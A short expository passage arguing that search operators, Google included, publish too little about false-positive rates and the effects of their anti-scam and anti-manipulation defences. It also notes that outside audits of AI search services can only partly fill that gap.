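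Google's public figures on enforcement are not much more informative. In May 2025, Search Engine Roundtable reported that better AI was helping Google Search stop 20 times more scam pages. Either a better detector or a lower detection threshold would produce such an increase, but a lower threshold would also hide more legitimate pages. Interpreting the figure requires the false-positive rate, and search operators have mostly not published those rates or the effect of their defences on ordinary queries.

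News reports can't fill this gap, because journalists rarely write about manipulations that failed. *Humanity's Last Choice* (2026) includes audits comparing several AI search services in its list of newer research on optimised content. Outsiders could use such audits to estimate how often harmless planted pages get past a service's defences, but only the operator can run the same queries with those defences switched off.
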